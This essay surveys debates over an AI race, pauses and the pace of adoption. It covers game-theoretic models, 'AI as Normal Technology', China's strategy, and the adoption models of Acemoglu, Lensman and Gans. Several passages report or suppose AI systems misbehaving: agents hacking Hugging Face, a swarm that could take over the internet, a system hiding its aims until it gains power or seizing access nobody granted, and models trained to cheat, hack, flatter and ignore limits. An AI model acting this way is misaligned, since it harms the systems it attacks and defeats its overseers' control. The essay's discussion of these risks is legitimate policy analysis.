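They also think supporters of racing rely too heavily on technical safety research. Even AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could help someone seize power, provoke a preventive war, or gradually take over decisions from people as firms and governments competed. Laws and treaties would have to address these dangers, and both take time. Safety research also depends on being able to stop development, because a test that finds a dangerous model is of little use if the developer can't risk a delay. A race that doubles the speed of development also halves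 the time researchers have to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

These replies are in some tension, because if superintelligence gives a smaller advantage than Aschenbrenner thinks, a rival has less reason to start a war over it. But defenders of racing face a harder problem, since the large advantage they assume would make winning more valuable and trying to win more dangerous. Anthropic's position partly avoids this problem by treating a lead as useful but not decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count a contest for that kind of lead as a race to AGI, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

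### Whether restraint can hold

Defenders of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. According to both critical papers, the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. The table gives one country's payoffs. The last column, calculated from these payoffs, shows how likely the rival must be to show restraint before restraint is the better choice.

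| View | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Required chance that the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | restraint never pays |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | restraint never pays |
| With a less valuable victory | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | restraint never pays |
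| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the percentages in their table to show only the order of preference. Even after they add the dangers and reduce the value of victory, racing is still at least as good as restraint in every situation. Restraint becomes worthwhile only when they add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules. Someone who thinks such cooperation is unrealistic can therefore accept most of their paper and still want to race.

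Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence is unrealistic. He compares it to a world with no nuclear weapons, in which anyone who secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. The arms treaties of the 1980s were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, the temptation to cheat would be enormous.

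Hunter Ash, another defender of racing, argues that deterrence also fails. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building superintelligence and using it may be the same act. A country that held back would then have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

A philosophy teacher answers Ash in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) with a simple model. Let $W$ be the gain from winning, $D$ the loss from a catastrophe, and $q$ the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival holds back, a country should also hold back when

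$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10 percent or more, so with their estimates, an agreement is possible in the model.

The growth forecast affects the threshold through $W$. If explosive growth made winning ten times as valuable, the threshold would rise from 10 to 53 percent, close to Ash's figure. But Jones's results suggest that ten times as much wealth would increase welfare by much less than a factor of ten. Governments that race mainly for security may also care little about the extra income.

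Ash's worry about losing returns once neither side can be sure what the other is doing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the rivals are equally likely to win. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Fear of domination therefore increases the need for verification even where it doesn't make a treaty impossible. (Formal race models, in which rivals also choose how much safety to give up, examine these incentives in more detail.)

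Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other intelligence methods can detect. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, since armies and businesses use the same systems. They take this reasoning from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Vaynman and Volpe argue there that AI inspections would expose too many military and commercial secrets, so they propose a cartel of leading countries and companies that would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms might eventually make large data centres unnecessary, which would weaken verification just as it became most important.

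Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence through sabotage, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. This could buy time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether the idea is worth the risk.

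Preparing to race can make restraint less likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely by describing AI as a matter of national survival. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were publishing many of their models. Part of their evidence has since weakened. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private, and described China's government as highly motivated to lead.

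Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both answer that a lead would make cooperation easier. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Aschenbrenner would use part of the lead to improve safety, for example by pausing for six months during the most rapid progress. At 30 percent growth, cutting a two-year lead to 18 months would leave the American economy 43 percent larger than its rival's instead of 61 percent. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put the United States four months behind.

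## AI as Normal Technology: what slow adoption implies for races and pauses

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect a country to gain a great deal from having the most capable AI models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a new model changes little until people have learned to use it, which could take decades. They made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conclude that governments should not treat AI as a race or rely on holding the technology back.

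*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Neither work forecasts GDP, but a very large effect can take years to show up in growth figures. If AI doubled output over 40 years, it would add an average of about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth. If most of the gain came late, as it did with electricity, the gain over the first decade could still be close to Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 percent.

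### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns a method into products, such as a translation app. Diffusion includes the changes that people, firms and laws must make before those products are very useful.

"AI as Normal Technology" claims less about invention than about the other two stages. It argues that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and that one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. It cites an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But it argues that its forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other two stages would still be slow.

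Applying AI is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could only expand road tests as fast as safety allowed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss delays that arise because developers have to wait for data from real use and because people may not want to be test subjects. Testing in advance is a poor substitute for real use. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis.

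Diffusion depends on how fast organisations can change. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

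Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish having access to a tool from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day.

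Those numbers are old for AI, and programming now provides a better test. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI writes practically all the code at many companies. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their customers have gained. This supports the essay, because the final benefit lagged even after the companies had fully adopted the tool. But programmers changed how they work in a year or two, which counts against the essay's timetable. Programming may be unusual, because a programmer can adopt a new tool without waiting for a regulator or a new building.

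### Ding on invention and national power

If diffusion is the slow stage, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains most from it. Narayanan and Kapoor take this point from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks long-run economic power depends more on how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. He disputes the common view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

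One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the new chemical industry, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the foremost economic power. Ding's explanation is that leading new industries mattered less than spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, which the United States did more widely than its rivals. American manufacturers used similar machines to make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and common standards helped methods pass from one industry to the next. Britain and Germany had excellent scientists and inventors, but fewer people who could apply these methods across the economy.

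Acemoglu's formula gives the same result for AI. With his inputs, AI saves 14.4 percent of the cost of 4.6 percent of tasks, which raises productivity by 0.66 percent. Suppose a rival's models save only four fifths as much, but its firms use them in twice as many tasks. The rival's gain is

$$0.092 \times 0.115 \approx 0.0106$$

or 1.06 percent, which is 60 percent more than the country with the better models. A government that locked down its AI laboratories to protect a lead, as Aschenbrenner recommends, could therefore fall behind economically if secrecy kept its own firms from using the technology.

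Ding's case has limits as a guide to AI. AI may do some of the work of fitting itself to a new business, whereas machine tools could not train the engineers who installed them. His history also explains how countries build economic strength over decades, not how they might gain a sudden military advantage. And his case replaces one race with another, because governments can compete over adoption too. RAND describes five separate contests between countries: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market, and to manage its large-scale risks.

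### A race with no finish line

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They argue that whether a system transforms the world depends on what people let it do, so nobody can tell on the day of its release whether it will. For the same reason, they consider nuclear weapons a bad comparison.

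The races that worry Narayanan and Kapoor are those to sell unsafe products. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety when other people bore the cost of accidents, until regulation made the companies pay. In self-driving cars, the more careful company has done better so far. Waymo leads, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome has been worse in social media, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour separate rules for each industry.

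"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have little reason to race by relaxing AI safety. A country that lets hospitals or airlines use unsafe AI mostly harms its own people, so it gains nothing by being careless. The essay points to nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but there was no comparable race to build reactors. It explicitly excludes military AI, the main concern of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, so its argument weakens the economic case for racing but does not address the military one.

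The Harvard economist Jason Furman covers both in an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, and he also thinks the race has no finish line. He compares AI companies to carmakers that raise their top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to few people other than racing drivers. He expects the United States and China to keep copying each other's discoveries. It also isn't clear that one company will dominate, as Google did in search and Meta in social networks. People had to join Facebook because their friends were there, but someone can use Claude while their friends use ChatGPT, and switching is easy.

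Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where he thinks the second-best model may not work at all. He also considers the danger of rogue AI systems a problem that countries share. That fits poorly with the claim that accidents stay local, since a system that escaped control in one country could attack computers in any other.

### Whether China is racing

The case for racing also depends on what the rival wants. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan writes that they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education and public services. The national AI Plus programme promotes this. Chinese companies release many models for anyone to download, which has made the models popular with developers abroad. The robot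 maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

China may have chosen this strategy partly out of necessity. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies have much less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan himself counts these limits among the reasons for China's strategy, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. China is also working urgently to make its own advanced chips.

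The risk of an American pause depends on why China focuses on adoption. If China prefers adoption to AGI, the United States could slow down without giving up much, but if China merely lacks chips, it might use the pause to catch up and then continue. Chan's evidence shows where Chinese policy is directed now, but it can't show what the government would do with ten times as much computing power.

### Resilience or restriction

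Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for accidents and attacks instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call the first approach resilience and the second nonproliferation. Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences to build AI, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

"AI as Normal Technology" begins its argument for resilience with the limited information a model has about its user. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish advertising from an attempt to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. The paper also argues that restrictions create weak points by reducing the number of models in use. If most businesses rely on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows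 in the 2000s.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted this view's economic claims but not its safety claims. He found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. Yet he thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary rules, including bans on selling some products.

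Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to control more and more of what companies and researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids from hackers, and on checking orders for synthetic biological materials.

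Chips are a partial counterexample, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chan thinks export controls have slowed China in the near term, though they have also pushed it to develop its own industry. A delay of a few months can also be useful if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They call chip controls a modest measure and say that restricting access to advanced AI might help for a while.

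Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice, because it requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act, and the US government has a poor record of organising that. Some of their proposals would backfire if they are wrong about AI. Open models, for example, help defenders and limit the power of large companies, but they would make an uncontrollable superintelligence harder to contain. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

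### What slow adoption implies for a pause

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say people can worry less about how fast AI improves, because its benefits and harms come from its use. They also object to basing policy on estimates of existential risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases, but AI catastrophe has no past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its risk differ by orders of magnitude. They think a government should not limit people's freedom based on such disputed estimates.

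Slow adoption also means a pause would cost the economy little. Acemoglu's forecast covers only gains from what current AI could do, so a pause would preserve nearly all of them. A post on the blog Continuations argues that a negotiated slowdown would even benefit AI companies, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do. Their revenue could catch up while their spending on data centres fell.

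A pause would do more economic harm if firms were waiting for better models. Some surely are, since unreliable AI is hard to use where errors are expensive. But Narayanan and Kapoor cannot give this much weight, because they believe better capabilities will not remove the main barriers to adoption.

With Acemoglu's growth forecast, a one-year delay is worthwhile in Jones's second model if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 50,000. Someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate can hardly be sure that a pause would achieve less than that, so uncertainty about the risk doesn't settle the matter in favour of carrying on. The case against pausing therefore has to rest on something other than growth. Narayanan and Kapoor can make two serious arguments of this kind: that a pause would add little safety, because slow adoption already gives society time, and that enforcing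 it would concentrate power in governments and a few companies.

Their position has softened somewhat. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticised people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. But it also said that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo does not become a goal in itself.

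People who expect much larger effects from AI can also oppose a slowdown. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It opposes slowing work on defences because adversaries will keep improving their means of attack.

### Commercial races under slow growth

Low growth would not stop companies from racing each other. Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66 percent is worth about 220 billion dollars a year to the United States by the end of the decade. That is small for a country, but a company that took a tenth of it from a competitor would gain 22 billion dollars a year, even if the shift added nothing to the economy as a whole.

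If AI adds little to growth, it is hard to explain why four American companies plan to spend 650 billion dollars in 2026, unless each expects to win customers from the others or to sell heavily abroad. Furman thinks such spending would make sense if one company were going to take most of the market, but he doubts that one will. Customers can switch easily, which makes lasting dominance unlikely but also means that a company that slows down alone can lose them at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety, and this warning applies whether AI raises growth by a tenth of a point or by thirty points.

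### Danger before economic impact

The most serious problem for the essay is that a model could become dangerous in a laboratory long before it changed the economy. Hospitals, banks and courts might take 20 years to adopt AI because of their rules and habits, but those rules do not bind an AI company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments. The model's abilities could rise for years while GDP grew at its usual rate, and the first clear sign of trouble might be an accident or an attack. Slow adoption would then be a reason for more concern, since economic changes would provide less warning.

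A small example occurred in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, identifies the event behind the essay as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei warned that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of AI agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. American productivity was growing at about its postwar average at the time. The hack shows that AI can do harm before other industries adopt it, though it is not evidence that AI could cause extinction.

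In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety is therefore separate from their case for slow growth, and depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They point to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this and anyone can download them, yet they are now mainly used for defence. The comparison is encouraging for large software companies, which can test and repair their own products, but less so for a small hospital with old computers, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise.

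Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the way organisations grant responsibility protects against AI that acts against its developers' wishes. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. A cleverer system might behave well until it had gained power. They treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

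*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this and the forecast of slow diffusion. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, and it denies that people can safely control advanced AI without also giving it the right goals. The two camps have also worked on a joint statement of what they agree on. The paperclip example supports the AI Futures Project in one respect, because it assumes that a system has only the powers somebody chose to give it, whereas a system that is good at hacking could take access that nobody granted.

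Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, adoption could still be slow, but AI would be harder to control than they expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor have come to take one version of the laboratory danger more seriously. This is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop of automated AI research that Aschenbrenner expects. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, but admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September he argued that people would still do the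 parts of research that are too vague to hand over to AI, and that this bottleneck helps them stay in control. A loop with no people in it could remove that protection, and he argued that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

Such a rule would restrict what a company does in its own laboratory, before any customer uses the result. This is a large concession from Narayanan, who thinks the risks of AI come from its deployment. He still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world. But an AI well short of superintelligence can still cause damage through a hack.

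The remaining question is whether anyone would notice AI starting to automate its own research. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised the claim that this took a single prompt, because the prompt was thousands of lines long. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Open-ended research was harder for the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as an early warning. They find that AI improves fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. Breaking into a computer is one of those tasks, so agents could develop dangerous hacking skills while still failing at research.

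## Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will adopt AI slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast people should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. They also find that if the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. This contradicts the common view that the faster AI would make the economy grow, the more we lose by waiting.

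### Learning while waiting

The model has many sectors, and each can use either an old technology or AI, whose productivity grows faster. AI may also have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster, after which AI does damage in every sector that uses it. Only some sectors can then go back to the old technology. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

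Acemoglu and Lensman treat the damage from misusing AI as proportional to its productivity, because they expect a more capable technology to do more harm. For example, an AI that writes better can also write more convincing disinformation.

Society starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the flaw exists. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster is some evidence that AI is safe. The believed chance of a flaw falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40. This evidence builds up whether or not anyone uses AI.

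A sector that adopts AI now gains some extra output but may be unable to stop using it if the disaster comes. A sector that waits gives up that output but can still adopt later. Waiting is most valuable where the potential damage is greatest, so the riskiest sectors should adopt last. Adoption speeds up over time because each time the believed probability of disaster halves, the potential damage society can accept roughly doubles. Once that probability is low, it halves about every 14 years.

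### The adoption rule

Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and with AI, and let $g_O$ and $g_N$ be their growth rates. The damage after a disaster is $d$ times AI's output, $\mu$ is the belief that the flaw exists, $\lambda$ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it does, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. With a discount rate of $\rho$, and if AI suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt when

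$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is what AI adds this year. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the chance that a disaster traps the sector this year. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds AI's output in every later year.

Faster growth widens AI's advantage over the old technology, which favours adoption, but it also makes a permanent loss much larger. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of a permanent loss is 71 times the first year's loss if the loss grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. AI's future benefits do not appear in the rule, because society can have them whether the sector adopts this year or next.

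Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, that damage ranges from one to five times AI's output, and that half the sectors cannot switch back. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if AI grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The table gives more results calculated from their rule. Its first row assumes that the gain Acemoglu forecasts from AI continues indefinitely.

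| Growth with AI, per year | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.066% | year 46 | year 63 | year 71 |
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

With 3.8 percent growth, adoption starts earlier than with 2.6 percent but finishes later. The two paths cross around year 22, when only 7 percent of sectors use AI. So faster growth justifies a slower pace mainly in the riskier sectors. Adoption is slowest under Acemoglu's own forecast, because AI takes decades to add enough output to justify the risk. That row keeps the danger unchanged, though, and someone who expects so little from AI would probably expect less damage too.

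Several of these dates depend heavily on the assumptions. No sector adopts in the early years because AI starts out no more productive than the old technology. If AI were already 25 percent more productive, the safest sectors should adopt at once. Faster learning also shortens the wait. If a disaster would arrive within 5 years on average, full adoption should take about 21 years at 2.6 percent growth and 25 at 3.8 percent. The initial 20 percent belief is a rough guess, which Acemoglu and Lensman made by doubling a median expert estimate of existential risk to include lesser harms.

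The model also does not work for explosive growth. AI's growth rate must stay below the discount rate, since otherwise the future would be infinitely valuable. Growth of 30 percent a year would therefore require a discount rate above 30 percent, and few people would discount the future that heavily. The gap between 43 and 59 years arises largely because the growth rate of 3.8 percent is so close to the 4 percent discount rate.

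### A two-period example

A two-period version of the same reasoning can include explosive growth. Suppose a sector produces 100 units per decade with the old technology, and AI multiplies that output by a fixed factor each decade. A sector that has adopted AI cannot go back. If AI is harmful, everyone finds out at the end of the first decade, and the damage in the second decade is twice AI's output.

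If AI is safe, the sector will use it in the second decade either way, so adopting now gains only the first decade's extra output. If AI is harmful, a sector that waited still produces 100, while one that adopted loses as much as AI produces.

| Growth with AI | AI's output in each decade | Gain from adopting now | Loss if AI is harmful | Highest chance of harm worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
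| 0.66% a decade (Acemoglu) | 100.7, then 101.3 | 0.66 | 201 | 0.3% |
| 7.2% a year | 200, then 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 30% a year | 1,379, then 19,005 | 1,279 | 19,105 | 6.7% |

If the chance of harm is 10 percent, the sector should adopt now at 7.2 percent growth, but wait if growth is low or explosive. With low growth, it has too little to gain from adopting now. With explosive growth, it has a great deal to gain in the first decade, but almost 15 times as much to lose in the second.

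This depends on the damage growing along with AI's output. If the damage stayed at 200 units, explosive growth would make it trivial, and the sector should adopt AI regardless of the risk. It should also do so if the damage is only half of AI's output, since a trapped sector would still produce about 9,500 units. Acemoglu and Lensman prove more generally that faster growth calls for faster adoption when the damage is smaller than AI's output. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large makes a longer wait worthwhile.

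In all of these calculations, society is indifferent to risk and cares only about average output. The case for caution therefore comes from the ability to wait and learn, rather than from the shrinking value of extra consumption, as in Jones's model. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, which they accept may be a poor way to represent human extinction.

### Learning by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption that society learns about AI's harms just by waiting. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Lab learning works for drugs and building materials, where tests reveal a good deal about later performance, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example,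 a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and have much broader effects once millions of people use it.

In Gans's model, society learns by using AI, and wider use makes it more likely to discover any harm. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if everyone adopts it, that it does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and that society gives the second period 90 percent as much weight as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm $\mu$ were below 25 percent. If society can learn by trying AI and can stop using it afterwards, trying it is worthwhile when

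$$1 - 4\mu + 0.9\,(1-\mu) > 0$$

or when the chance of harm is below 39 percent. Society should then accept an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn. (Gans's 2024 manuscript gives a higher limit because of a wrong sign in its general formula.)

If adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning leads optimists to start with less AI adoption than they otherwise would, and some pessimists to start with more. With the same numbers, a government that sees a 20 percent chance of harm would adopt AI everywhere if it could learn nothing, but should begin with about 69 percent of the economy if it can learn. At a 26 percent chance of harm, it would reject AI without learning, but should begin with about 47 percent if it can learn.

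Gans does not vary the growth rate, but it is easy to do so in his model. Suppose both benefits and damage grow 14-fold between the two periods, as they would after a decade of 30 percent annual growth. If adoption is reversible, society should try AI even if the chance of harm is as high as 82 percent, because a trial now informs a much bigger decision later. If adoption is irreversible, the government that sees a 20 percent risk should begin with 51 percent of the economy instead of 69 percent. Explosive growth can therefore justify faster or slower adoption, depending on whether adoption is reversible.

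Gans's argument also applies to calls for a pause. According to a summary of his article, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the case for a pause is a case for learning about harms during it. If people cannot learn in that time, only those who are very worried about AI have a reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Gans resumed the dispute in October 2026. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that companies teach models to cheat and ignore limits by training them to score well on narrow measures. He compares the most advanced models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, and wants to confine AI to clearly defined areas such as legal work. He sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control.

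Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that such walls would prevent experiments and leave discovery to a few organisations. If governments had imposed them earlier, he writes, most people would not be using AI today. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, much as societies manage flawed people. This approach is reasonable for harms people can repair, but in Gans's own model, optimists should be more cautious when adoption is irreversible.

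Small trials are an obvious compromise. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends them as an alternative to a pause, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that experiments in a few sectors deserve further study. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses the same choice for a single company. A company that runs a pilot learns how to use AI without paying the full cost of deployment, and can still abandon it. If the company waits, it pays nothing but learns nothing about its own use of AI. A trial in ten schools could show whether an AI tutor helps students, but not how AI-written disinformation affects a national election.

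### Taxes and limits on risky sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman do not think firms would choose the right pace on their own, because firms bear only part of the damage they cause. In one illustration, firms bear all the damage in the safest sectors but less than half in the riskiest. They then complete adoption after roughly 30 years instead of 43 at 2.6 percent growth, and after 40 instead of 59 at 3.8 percent. Firms might also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media companies could profit from AI that fills their platforms with disinformation, so they might adopt it early even if it did enormous damage to democracy.

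The ideal remedy in the model is a separate tax on AI use in each sector, equal to the expected damage that the sector's firms ignore. In a sector where a disaster would cost society four times AI's output but cost the firms only twice that output, the tax starts at 71 percent of the sector's output from AI if growth is 2.6 percent. If growth is 3.8 percent, it starts at 500 percent, which amounts to a ban.

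The tax eventually falls to zero if $\lambda$ is greater than AI's growth rate, that is, if society learns faster than the potential damage grows. At 30 percent growth, a flaw would normally have to come to light within about three years. This example goes beyond the model's limits, but it shows why explosive growth would require much faster learning.

A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler but cannot change the order in which they adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use AI freely and bars high-risk ones from using it until a set date. They compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Regulators would need to know roughly where AI could do the most damage, and existing audit and disclosure laws might provide some of that information.

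### A speed limit for an uninformed regulator

A regulator may not know whether society will learn more by waiting or by using AI. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well in either case. In their model, the regulator oversees an AI company that may know more than the regulator does. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it suffers less if things go wrong or gains more if they go right. Once the company has scaled up the technology, this cannot be reversed.

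Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and chooses its own pace. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society, which is more cautious than the company, would want it to slow down too. The cap is needed when the company wants to go faster than society would like.

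This develops the two economists' earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which companies learn only by experimenting. The best rule in that paper combined a fixed charge with a hard limit on total experimentation. The charge did not rise with each further experiment, so a company stayed free to stop when it got bad news. Without the hard limit, society's worst-case losses could be unbounded.

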